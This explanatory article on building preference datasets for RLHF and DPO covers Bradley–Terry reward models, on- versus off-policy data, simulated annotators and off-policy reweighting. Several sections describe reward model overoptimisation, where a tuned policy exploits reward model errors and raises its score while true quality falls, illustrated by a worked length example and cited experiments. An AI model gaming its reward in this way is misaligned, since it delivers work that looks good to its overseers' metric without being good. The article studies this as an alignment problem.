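# Choosing Which Model Responses to Compare in Preference Datasets

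## How comparisons between two responses train a model

Language models learn to write by predicting text, mostly from the web. This makes them fluent and teaches them many facts, but it does not teach them to favor helpful or accurate answers over other plausible ones. Developers therefore add later stages of training, many of which use preference data. Each record in this data shows which of two responses to the same prompt a person or another model judged better. Training on these choices works partly because, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people and models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

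Two families of methods use these records to improve a model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then tunes the language model to score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes the language model on the choices themselves, without a separate reward model. With either method, someone first has to decide which two responses the judge will see.

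### From a prompt to a label

A language model answers a prompt by giving every possible next word a probability, drawing one, and repeating, so the same prompt can produce a different response each time. Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. For the prompt "Why do leaves change colour in autumn?", two draws from the policy might yield one response that says chlorophyll breaks down and exposes yellow pigment, and another that attributes the change entirely to frost. An annotator labels the chlorophyll response as better. The prompt, the two responses and the label make up one comparison.

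The label holds very little information. Annotators in Anthropic's early RLHF work marked their choice on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, but training used only which response they preferred. The label also doesn't mean that the preferred response is right. Lambert notes that the model can still learn from a pair when both responses are wrong or both are correct, because the label records only that one was preferred over the other.

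### Scores and the Bradley–Terry formula

To learn from such labels, a reward model needs a link between scores and choices. The usual one is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of all kinds, and which also underlies chess ratings. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

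$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With scores of 1 and 0 the formula gives $2.718/(2.718+1)$, or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Disagreement is thus part of the model: with a gap of 1, roughly one label in four should go to the response with the lower score.

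The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising, on average over all comparisons,

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. If the reward model currently scores the chlorophyll answer 1 and the frost answer 0, the loss is 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round it is 1.31. A training step raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected one, with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the wrong outcome: 0.27 when it had the order right by one point, 0.73 when it had the order wrong by one point, and only 0.02 when it had the order right by four.

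The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing, and that amount can vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues define two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by some function $f(x)$ of the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same choices and, under the usual RLHF objective, lead to the same best policy. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. The labels also don't show whether either response is good. If both are poor, the reward model learns only which is less poor, and the score it gives a good response that nobody sampled depends on how it generalises from its training pairs.

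### From scores to a changed policy

RLHF now tunes the policy to raise its average score while keeping it close to a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. During this stage, the reward model scores new responses generated by the policy. It was trained on other responses, and this distribution shift can make its scores less accurate.

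DPO reaches the same objective by algebra. For any reward $r$, the best policy under the objective has a known form,

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Estimating $Z(x)$ is too expensive in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$, and the term with $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences within a prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the DPO loss. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the policy in training, and let

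$$g_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

be its gain in log-probability over the reference for response $y$. The loss, again averaged over comparisons, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big).$$

The expression is the reward model loss with $\beta\, g_\theta$ in place of the score. In that sense DPO also fits a reward, which is high for a response that the policy is more likely to write than the reference is. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, this form can represent any reward consistent with the Bradley–Terry model, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. The KL penalty still enters through $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states.

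At the first step $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so both implicit scores are zero and the implied probability of the correct label is 50%. The update makes the chlorophyll answer more likely and the frost answer less likely, and updates shrink as the implicit scores come to agree with the label. If $\beta$ is 0.1, an implied probability of 73% requires the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's to be about 22,000 times what it is under the reference model. For a 200-word response, a gain of about 5% per word is enough, because the probability of a response is a product over all its words.

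RLHF and DPO use the pair differently. In RLHF, the two responses train only the reward model, and the policy then learns from new responses that it generates itself. DPO trains the policy on the two responses themselves, so the update directly changes the policy's probabilities only on text that the dataset's builder chose. If the policy would never write either response, much of the update changes the probability of text that was already improbable.

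### On-policy and off-policy data

In reinforcement learning, data are on-policy if they come from the policy being trained. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, apply this term literally and count data as on-policy only if the policy generates them at the same training step that uses them. Responses from the initial checkpoint (a saved version of the model) count as off-policy once training has moved on.

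Human labelling can hardly keep data strictly on-policy, because a policy changes at every training step, while a typical contract with a data vendor, as Lambert describes it, lasts six weeks with weekly deliveries. People who work with preference data therefore use "on-policy" more loosely, for responses from the model in training or a recent checkpoint of it. They call responses off-policy if other models, people or much older checkpoints wrote them. Rafailov and colleagues' basic recipe samples both responses from the starting model, collects labels and trains on the fixed set, so its data are on-policy only in the loose sense. The SHP dataset, with 385,000 preferences between answers that people wrote, is off-policy in both senses. The loose sense has no agreed cut-off for how old a checkpoint may be, so it is necessary to check which model wrote the responses in any given experiment.

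The distinction concerns the data, not the algorithm. A team can run DPO on fresh samples if it has a judge to label them as they appear, and it can train a reward model for RLHF on a downloaded dataset.

### Four decisions behind a pair

Anyone who builds a preference dataset decides where the responses come from. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes and builds on the PRISM dataset, which collected responses in two ways within a single conversation. Each of its 1,500 participants wrote an opening prompt and rated up to four responses from different models, out of a pool of 21. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, and at every later turn the participant rated two responses from it.

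The builder also decides how to sample responses and which two to compare. Temperature, a setting that makes word choices more varied or more predictable, affects how much two responses from one model differ, and the number of draws determines how many candidates there are. Four candidates make six possible pairs, and the margin, or gap in quality between the two responses, may be small in one pair and large in another. Some builders choose the pair partly at random. In UltraFeedback and the datasets derived from it, the preferred response is the highest-rated candidate, and the rejected one is a random pick from those with lower scores.

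The policy improves during training while the responses in the dataset stay the same, so the builder has to decide when to generate responses with a newer version of the model and collect another round of comparisons.

### Simulated annotators

A fair test of any of these decisions requires training a model on each of several datasets that differ in one respect. With human annotators, this gets expensive quickly. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, paid about $3,000 for labels on 10,000 pairs and another $242 to evaluate each model. Most controlled experiments therefore use a simulated annotator, a model that labels the pairs in place of people.

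*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large reward model as the judge. The scores of this "gold" model, which has 6 billion parameters, define true quality. It labels 100,000 pairs, which are then used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Because every response has a gold score, it is possible to detect overoptimisation, in which training raises the small model's score while true quality stalls or falls. The paper shifts each model's scores so that the initial policy averages zero, since otherwise the scores of different reward models would not be comparable.

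Their gold model always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, two responses whose scores differ by 0.1 should split annotators almost evenly. The model's labels for pairs with similar scores were therefore far more reliable than human labels would be, which matters for any experiment on how far apart the two scores should be. Sampling the labels from probabilities would have been closer to human behaviour, but the team got noisier results when they tried it.

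The other common design is to prompt a general language model to act as the judge. Dubois and colleagues built a pool of 13 such annotators from different models and prompts. The pool agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). For training, they also flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. Across a set of methods and existing models, the rankings by simulated and human feedback had a correlation of 0.98.

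That figure describes the broad order, but small gaps were less reliable. Human judges preferred a model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples to one fine-tuned on 52,000 (win rates of 44.3% and 40.7% against a common opponent), while the simulated judges ranked them the other way round. The choice of judge also changed a substantive conclusion. With human labels, and with the noisy pool, optimising the policy hard against the reward model eventually made it worse. With one consistent GPT-4 prompt as the judge, no such decline appeared, although that prompt agreed with people slightly more often than the pool did. An experimenter using only that judge would have concluded that optimisation could safely continue much longer. All the models trained in the study started from a single 7-billion-parameter model, and the prompts were simple, single-turn requests.

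Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants, had each of them talk to four models blind, and then had GPT-4o play each participant from a written profile. The simulated participants gave the four models almost the same overall standing as the real ones did (correlations of 0.98 and 0.99), though four models are few for a correlation. Predicting one person's favourite was much harder. GPT-4o picked it 40.1% of the time when it read the person's own conversations and 32.3% when it held its own, against 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it also ranked the first model in its input as best in 44.9% of trials and the last in 7.2%; for people, every position stayed between 23% and 29%. The experiment randomised the order, which stops this bias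 from favouring any one model, but the bias still adds errors to the labels. GPT-4o is an old model, and Kirk and colleagues caution that prompting it with a profile is a fairly naive form of simulation, so newer models and better simulation methods may be more accurate.

Even an excellent simulator leaves out some of the ways human labels fail. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists several: annotators rush because they are paid per item, they are a poor sample of the public, and they reward answers that sound confident. In one experiment it cites, people with unlimited time still missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. A gold reward model can't miss errors this way, because its score defines quality. If people overlook more mistakes in a strong model's polished text than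 in a weak model's clumsy text, then the choice of which model writes the responses affects the labels, and an experiment with a gold reward model can't detect this.

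## Why a reward model becomes less accurate as the model it scores changes

A reward model usually learns from responses that a policy wrote before tuning began. Tuning then changes the policy to raise its scores, and the policy starts writing responses that were rare or absent in the comparisons. The reward model must extrapolate to score these responses, and some of its scores will be too high. Tuning rewards a mistaken high score as much as a deserved one, so the overrated responses become more common, leading to overoptimisation.

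### How tuning moves the policy

In RLHF, the comparisons normally come from the model that tuning starts from, so at the first step the policy's responses resemble those the reward model was trained on. Every later step shifts probability towards high-scoring responses. The formula for the best policy contains the factor $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so if $\beta$ is 1 and one response scores 9 points higher than another, the ratio of their probabilities is about 8,000 times what it was in the starting model. Tuning can therefore turn a response the starting model almost never wrote into the tuned model's usual answer.

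Suppose, for example, that quality depends only on a response's length $L$, on a scale from 0 (a single line) to 4 (several pages), and that true quality is $4L - L^2$. Lengths 0 to 4 then have quality 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0, so a medium length is best. The reward model can only fit a straight line. The starting policy writes lengths 0 and 1 in 49.5% of cases each and longer responses in the remaining 1%, so annotators almost always compare lengths 0 and 1. For simplicity, suppose they compare nothing else.

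The true gap between these two lengths is 3 points, so annotators prefer length 1 in about 95% of comparisons. A linear reward model with slope 3 fits this data exactly. But it scores length 3 at 9, when the true value is 3, and length 4 at 12, when the true value is 0, so it wrongly ranks length 4 above length 3.

The table shows the results of tuning the policy against this line, first with a strong penalty for diverging from the reference policy and then with a weaker one.

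| Policy | Share of lengths 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 (%) | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 49.5, 49.5, 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.55 | 1.52 |
| Tuned with $\beta = 3$ | 25.3, 68.8, 3.0, 1.5, 1.4 | 2.55 | 2.23 |
| Tuned with $\beta = 1$ | 0.5, 9.3, 3.0, 11.3, 75.9 | 10.59 | 0.74 |

Mild tuning helps because it mostly moves the policy from length 0 to length 1, where the line is right. With harder tuning, responses of length 4 make up three quarters of the output, up from one in 2,000 under the starting policy. The average score is almost seven times its starting value, but true quality has fallen by half. The reward model is the same in every row, and only the responses it scores have changed.

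Fresh comparisons of lengths 2 and 4 would correct this. Length 2 is truly better by 4 points, so the new line has slope $-2$. It ranks long responses correctly but wrongly puts length 0 above length 1. Pooling the two sets of comparisons in equal numbers doesn't help much. The best single line has a slope of about $-0.43$, still ranks length 0 above length 1, and gives length 2 only a 70% chance of beating length 4, when annotators would choose it 98% of the time.

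The reward model in this example fails both because a straight line can't fit a curve and because nobody compared any response longer than 1. A more flexible reward model, $aL + bL^2$, would still fail if annotators compared only lengths 0 and 1, because those comparisons only establish that $a + b = 3$. The true curve ($a = 4$, $b = -1$) and the straight line ($a = 3$, $b = 0$) fit the labels equally well. Unlike the straight line, the flexible model can recover the whole curve once annotators compare some longer responses.

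### Why unlimited old data may not be enough

Collecting more comparisons from the original policy might seem to be the cure. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that it can fail however many comparisons a team collects. Let $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta)$ be the average loss of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on comparisons whose responses both come from policy $\pi$. Call the starting policy $\pi^1$ and the policy at a later step $\pi^i$. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters that minimise the loss on the starting policy's comparisons, and $\theta^*$ those that minimise it on the later policy's. It follows from this definition that

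$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi^i}(\theta^*).$$

More comparisons from the starting policy bring the trained reward model closer to $\theta^\circ$, but the tuning step requires $\theta^*$, and the two are typically equal only at the first step. The policy update uses the reward model's scores, so errors in the scores generally cause errors in the update. RLHF may therefore fail to find the best policy even with unlimited comparisons and unlimited tuning.

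The argument depends on the assumption, stated by Ackermann and colleagues, that the reward model generally cannot represent the true human reward. Statisticians call this misspecification, and the straight line is an extreme case. If the reward model could represent the true reward, one set of parameters would minimise both losses. Unlimited old data would then be enough, because a language model gives every possible response some probability and would eventually produce all of them.

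A reward model with billions of parameters is far more flexible than a line, and real datasets are finite. In practice, a reward model may fail on new responses mainly because the old policy rarely wrote anything like them, as with the rare length-4 responses. The theory doesn't determine how much of an observed failure comes from this poor coverage and how much from the reward model's limited flexibility. The difference affects the choice of remedy, since better coverage addresses the first cause and a larger reward model addresses the second.

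### When no score can fit the preferences

Even a perfectly flexible reward model can depend on who wrote the responses, if people's preferences don't fit any set of scores. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove this for reward models that use the Bradley–Terry formula. Let $P(y \succ y')$ be the true probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$, and let $r^\pi$ be the best possible reward model for comparisons between responses from policy $\pi$. With unlimited data, every response $y$ that $\pi$ can write satisfies

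$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[P(y \succ y')\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}\big[\sigma\big(r^\pi(y) - r^\pi(y')\big)\big].$$

The left side is the share of comparisons that $y$ wins against responses from $\pi$, and the right side is the share that the reward model predicts. The two averages are equal, but the predictions for individual pairs may be wrong. Each score therefore summarises how a response does against a particular set of other responses. This leads to the theorem that if the best reward model gets even one pair wrong, some other policy that can write the same responses yields a different best reward model. The proof constructs such a policy by making one response in that pair more common and all other responses rarer.

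Munos and colleagues show how such preferences can arise with three people and three responses, A, B and C. One person ranks them C, A, B, another B, C, A, and the third A, B, C. Each person is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so no set of scores for the responses can match all three majority preferences.

If the policy writes A, B and C equally often, each response wins half its comparisons, and the reward model gives them equal scores. If the policy instead writes C half of the time and A and B a quarter of the time each, A's average win rate falls to 46%, C's stays at 50% and B's rises to 54%. The reward model then ranks B above A, although two people out of three prefer A. B gains only because it is compared more often with C, which it usually beats. If tuning then makes B the most common response and the team retrains the reward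 model on the new output, the retrained model ranks A highest.

Munos and colleagues propose learning a pairwise preference model instead, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a person prefers one to the other. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, the best estimate is the true probability $P(y \succ y')$, whichever policy wrote the two responses. A team could therefore keep its preference model from one round to the next and add to it. Because this model doesn't score each response separately, their method tunes the policy by comparing each of its responses with one from an alternative policy. The method aims for a policy that no other policy beats on average, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium.

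The advantage holds fully only in this ideal case. Munos and colleagues note that a real preference model, trained on limited data, may still depend on where the responses came from, because it is more accurate where it has more comparisons. They expect it to be less sensitive to this than a reward model, but they didn't design their summarisation experiments to show that either approach is better. The theorem also doesn't apply to preferences that fit the Bradley–Terry formula. In the length example, every choice follows from true scores, so the fitted line depends on the data only because it has to be straight. A pairwise model restricted to straight lines would make the same mistakes.

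### What experiments have measured

Reward models can be accurate on familiar responses. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using crowdworkers' labels on text from 52-billion-parameter language models. They grouped held-out comparisons by the gap between the two responses' scores and checked how often people preferred the higher-scoring response. For reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons, these rates were very close to those the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident, meaning that people agreed with them somewhat more often than the scores implied.

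Bai and colleagues limit this result to responses like those in the training data, with scores in the range they tested, and report significant failures as RLHF pushes scores much higher. Even within the tested range, accuracy dropped when they restricted the test to pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and it kept falling as they raised the threshold. They suggest that fine distinctions between good responses are harder to make, that the training data contained few very good responses, and that two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. Only the shortage of good examples involves distribution shift. The other two effects would make good pairs hard to tell apart even for a reward model trained on plenty of them, so the drop isn't a measure of the shift alone.

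One small set of errors looks more like a direct effect of unfamiliar text. On a benchmark of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model chose correctly 86% of the time, but it was confidently wrong on three items. In each, the better response admitted ignorance and the worse one was thorough but misleading. In the most extreme case, the worse response gave wrong numbers of electors in its description of the US presidential election. Anthropic researchers wrote that response, whereas the reward model had trained only on text from models, and Bai and colleagues think this may explain the error. Three items are too few to establish this, and the reward model may also have learned to favour confident answers from crowdworkers who rarely checked facts.

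Bai and colleagues tested how reward models behave during tuning by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They tuned the policy against one reward model and scored its responses with the other. The two models gave similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used for tuning gave higher scores than the independent one, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the model it was tuned against. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

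The test probably understates the problem because it misses errors that both reward models share. Both halves of the data came from the same models, and neither contained responses from the tuned policy. In the length example, both halves would contain only lengths 0 and 1, and both lines would have slope 3, so the two reward models would agree perfectly even while the policy produced length-4 responses of no value. A growing gap between two such models is good evidence of overoptimisation, but the absence of a gap is only weak evidence against it.

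For much of the tuning in the same experiments, the gain in score was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence. The KL penalty therefore limits distribution shift by keeping the policy near the responses that the reward model learned from, but it also makes the gain smaller.

A more direct test is to sample pairs from the current policy at each stage and check how often the reward model ranks them correctly. Ackermann and colleagues did this in a toy task, in which a response is a point on a plane and true quality is a wavy surface over it. Their reward model, a network with four hidden units, ranked pairs from the starting policy accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as tuning moved the policy. The true quality of the policy's responses improved at first and then got worse. For their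 language models they reported quality scores and win rates, so only the toy task shows the drop in accuracy directly. A four-unit network is close to the worst case for misspecification, so the speed of its decline isn't a forecast for large reward models.

### Reweighting old comparisons

The obvious remedy is to collect new labels on responses from the current policy, which Anthropic did about once a week in the later part of its project. But labels are slow and expensive to collect, so several methods are designed to adapt the reward model without new ones.

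Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old comparisons but give more weight to those that the current policy would be likely to produce. The weight of a comparison between a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ is

$$w = \frac{\pi^i(y_w \mid x)\;\pi^i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w \mid x)\;\pi^1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

If both responses have become ten times more likely since the start, their comparison gets 100 times the weight. Training on the weighted loss gives, on average, the same result as training on comparisons from the current policy. With enough data, the reward model therefore approaches $\theta^*$ rather than $\theta^\circ$. The method, called off-policy corrected reward modelling, needs no new responses or labels, but it does require the probability that the original policy gave to each response. A team that sampled the data itself can easily compute this probability, but the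 method can't be used with human-written answers or downloaded datasets whose generating models are unavailable.

The difficulty with reweighting is the size of the weights. In the length example, with the policy tuned at $\beta = 1$, a comparison of lengths 2 and 4 counts as much as 3.3 million comparisons of lengths 0 and 1. Among 280,000 pairs drawn from the starting policy, only about two would compare lengths 2 and 4, and about 280 would include a length-4 response. Those 280 pairs would carry most of the total weight, so the new reward model would depend mainly on one thousandth of the data. Reweighting can also only use judgements already in the dataset. If the data contained only lengths 0 and 1, every comparison between them would have the same weight and the slope would stay at 3.

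The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove has the same weakness. If no weight exceeds $W$ and no single loss exceeds $C$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the reward model's loss on the current policy's comparisons exceeds the best possible loss by at most

$$W\left(4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + C\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}\ln\tfrac{2}{\delta}}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how flexible the reward model is relative to that number. The bound shrinks to zero as the data grow, but it is proportional to the largest weight, which grows as the policy moves away.

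For this reason they shrink the weights in their language-model experiments, mainly by raising them to the power 0.001. In the length example, this reduces the factor of 3.3 million to about 1.015. Weights for real responses vary more, because each response has many tokens (words or parts of words). For responses of around 100 tokens, they describe this power as roughly averaging the probability ratio per token. The adjustment makes training stable but brings back part of the bias that reweighting was meant to remove. Retraining the reward model after each policy update would take too much computation, so they retrain it only after every 100,000 training samples. Each time, they also reset the KL penalty to measure distance from the current policy rather than the original one, reasoning that the new reward model is accurate there.

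### What reweighting achieved

The experiments used Gao, Schulman and Hilton's design, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the simulated annotator. It labelled about 278,000 pairs, always picking the response it scored higher. The policies had 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and learned either to summarise Reddit posts or to answer short chat requests. The reweighted method was trained in three stages. The table gives the share of final responses that the simulated annotator preferred to the dataset's reference response. It also includes a version of Reward Learning on Policy (RLP), which needs fresh responses but no new labels.

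| Task and policy | Standard RLHF | RLP | Reweighted reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 72.8% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | not run | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | not run | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 23.6% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 60.8% | 69.5% |

The gains are large for summaries and small for chat. Only the first row averages three runs. Its results varied between runs by about two to three points for standard RLHF and the reweighted method, so small differences elsewhere may be noise. When GPT-4.1 nano was the judge for both labels and evaluation, the result for summaries with Pythia 1B was similar, at 57.0% for standard RLHF and 70.4% for the reweighted method. The extra reward model training added about a fifth to the running time, from 549 to 653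 minutes.

Reweighting itself may not have produced most of the gain. Ackermann and colleagues also ran a version that kept the original reward model and only moved the reference point of the KL penalty. In this single-run test, standard RLHF won 59.6% of comparisons, the version with the moved reference point won 67.5%, and the full method won 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. Moving the reference point accounts for roughly two thirds of the improvement, and the reweighted reward model for the remaining four points. Such a small contribution from reweighting is plausible because the weights were close to uniform. Loosening the KL penalty in standard RLHF also improved its scores, though not to the level of the full method.

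These results support the narrower claim that a policy can improve by moving further than the usual penalty allows, and that a mildly reweighted reward model adds some further improvement. They offer little evidence on how well full reweighting would work for language models, because raw weights were tested only on the toy task, where three rounds of retraining brought the policy close to the best possible one.

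A related method, Weighted Preference Optimization (Zhou and colleagues, 2024), applies weights to DPO instead of to a reward model. It multiplies the DPO loss by the probability that the current policy gives to the two responses. Ackermann and colleagues point out that, because it leaves out the original policy's probabilities, it corrects for the shift only if the original policy was equally likely to write any response. In their experiments, it beat DPO in three of six settings, all three of them summarisation, and did worse in both chat settings, although they call its improvement over DPO consistent.

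### Using new responses without new labels

RLP, which Lang, Huang and Li proposed in 2024, samples new responses from the tuned policy and retrains the reward model with them. One variant uses the responses without labels to improve the reward model's internal representation of text. The other creates labels automatically. In the version that Ackermann and colleagues tested, the policy writes ten responses to each prompt, and a separate language model groups those with the same meaning. If the largest group has at least four responses, the method takes one from that group as the preferred response and one from another group as the rejected response.

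This has an advantage over reweighting, because the reward model trains on text that the current policy writes, including kinds of response that never occurred in the old data. But the method treats the policy's most frequent answer as the best one. That is reasonable for factual questions that the policy usually answers correctly, but not once overoptimisation has set in, because the most common response may then be the one that exploits the reward model. If the method grouped responses by length in the example above, it would label the 76% of responses at length 4 as preferred and so reinforce the reward model's error.

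In the table, RLP did worse than standard RLHF in three of the four settings where Ackermann and colleagues ran it, and its results for Pythia 1B summaries varied widely, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points over three runs. The test isn't decisive, because they found no public code and wrote their own version, with a lower threshold for the largest group than Lang and colleagues used. In the summarisation task, they also trained RLP on 200,000 samples, compared with 300,000 for standard RLHF. The reweighted method still won 71.4% of comparisons for Pythia 1B when it trained on the same 200,000 samples, so the shorter training doesn't explain why RLP did worse than that method.

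## Which models write the responses

A reward model is most accurate on responses that resemble its training data, which is a reason to have the current policy write both responses in a pair. Many teams also use other models. Some compare responses from sibling versions of their model, trained on different data, and others download comparisons between responses from outside models. The choice of models determines which differences annotators can judge and, with DPO, which text the policy learns to write.

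### The current checkpoint

The simplest method is to sample both responses from the current checkpoint. The labels then apply to text the policy produces, including its typical mistakes, and the team can compute the probabilities needed for reweighting.

A team that compares its current policy's responses has to sample and judge new ones whenever the policy changes. Sampling from a small model takes little compute. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) drew 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, or 1.28 million per language, and scored them all with a reward model. Human annotators cannot work at that pace, so a team that relies on them gets far fewer comparisons from each version of its model.

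If all responses come from the policy, annotators also see only what it already writes. In the length example above, 99% of the starting policy's responses have length 0 or 1, so annotators almost never see length 2, the best one. Two samples from one model also tend to share its gaps in knowledge. If a model has wrongly learned that frost alone turns leaves yellow, both responses may repeat the error, and the label will reflect some smaller difference between them.

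### Sibling variants

Meta has used sibling models to get more varied pairs without moving far from its own policy. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes annotators choosing between responses from two different variants of the model. Similarly, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues, 2024) describes having several models available for annotation at a time, replacing them as training went on, and taking the two responses to each prompt from two different models. These models were trained on different mixes of data, so they had different strengths. One might be better at code.

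Sending a coding prompt to both a code specialist and a generalist can produce one program that runs and one that doesn't, whereas two samples from the generalist might both fail. The reward model then learns to tell working code from broken code, and the responses still come from models that share the policy's pretraining and much of its style.

This method requires a team to train and run more than one model. It also creates a risk that doesn't arise when both responses come from the same model. If annotators usually prefer the code specialist, and the specialist also writes shorter introductions, the reward model may learn to favour short introductions.

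### Outside models

UltraFeedback, a dataset released by Cui, Yuan and colleagues in 2023, takes responses from a much wider range of models. For each of about 64,000 prompts, the team sampled four models from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker open models. GPT-4 scored the four responses. Training on this dataset exposes a small policy to answers that it could not have written itself. Anyone can reuse the comparisons without generating or labelling anything.

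Responses from outside models can also improve a reward model's predictions in regions that the policy hasn't reached. In the length example, suppose an outside model always writes responses of length 2, and annotators compare them with the policy's responses of length 0 and 1. Length 2 beats length 0 by 4 points and length 1 by 1 point. The flexible reward model $aL + bL^2$ must then satisfy $2a + 4b = 4$ and $a + 3b = 1$, which gives $a = 4$ and $b = -1$, the true curve. It correctly gives length 4 a reward of 0, although nobody compared a response of that length. A linear reward model would still score length 4 above length 2, because the longer response won both comparisons.

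The main drawback is that many of the labels concern text unlike the policy's own. Touvron and colleagues considered this when they trained the Llama 2 reward models, which had to judge only Llama 2's responses. They added open preference datasets to their own comparisons, saw no harm, and kept the open datasets because they might help the reward model generalise and make it harder to exploit. Meta had collected more than a million comparisons of its own by then, so a team with only a few thousand can't assume that adding outside data would be harmless. The observation also concerns only reward models, because Llama 2's policy never trained directly on the outside responses, whereas with DPO it would have.

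### How DPO uses the two responses

A reward model learns to score an outside response, whereas DPO changes how likely the policy is to write it. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, start their analysis from the gradient of the DPO loss, which for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,(1-p)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big],$$

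where $p$ is the probability of the correct label that the policy currently implies. Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one.

What such a step achieves depends on who wrote the responses. Suppose that one model, with probabilities $\mu(y \mid x)$, writes both responses independently, and let $W(y)$ be the average probability that response $y$ beats another response from the same model. At the first step $p$ is one half. Averaged over all pairs and labels, the update then moves the policy in the direction

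$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[(2W(y) - 1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

A response becomes more likely if it wins more than half its comparisons and less likely if it loses more than half. When $\mu$ is the policy itself, the update also moves the policy in the direction that most rapidly increases its average win rate against its current responses. When $\mu$ is another model, the update makes that model's good responses more likely relative to its bad ones, but the policy's own responses may not improve. The result is exact only at the first step, before the policy has changed.

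### Learning from text the policy would not write

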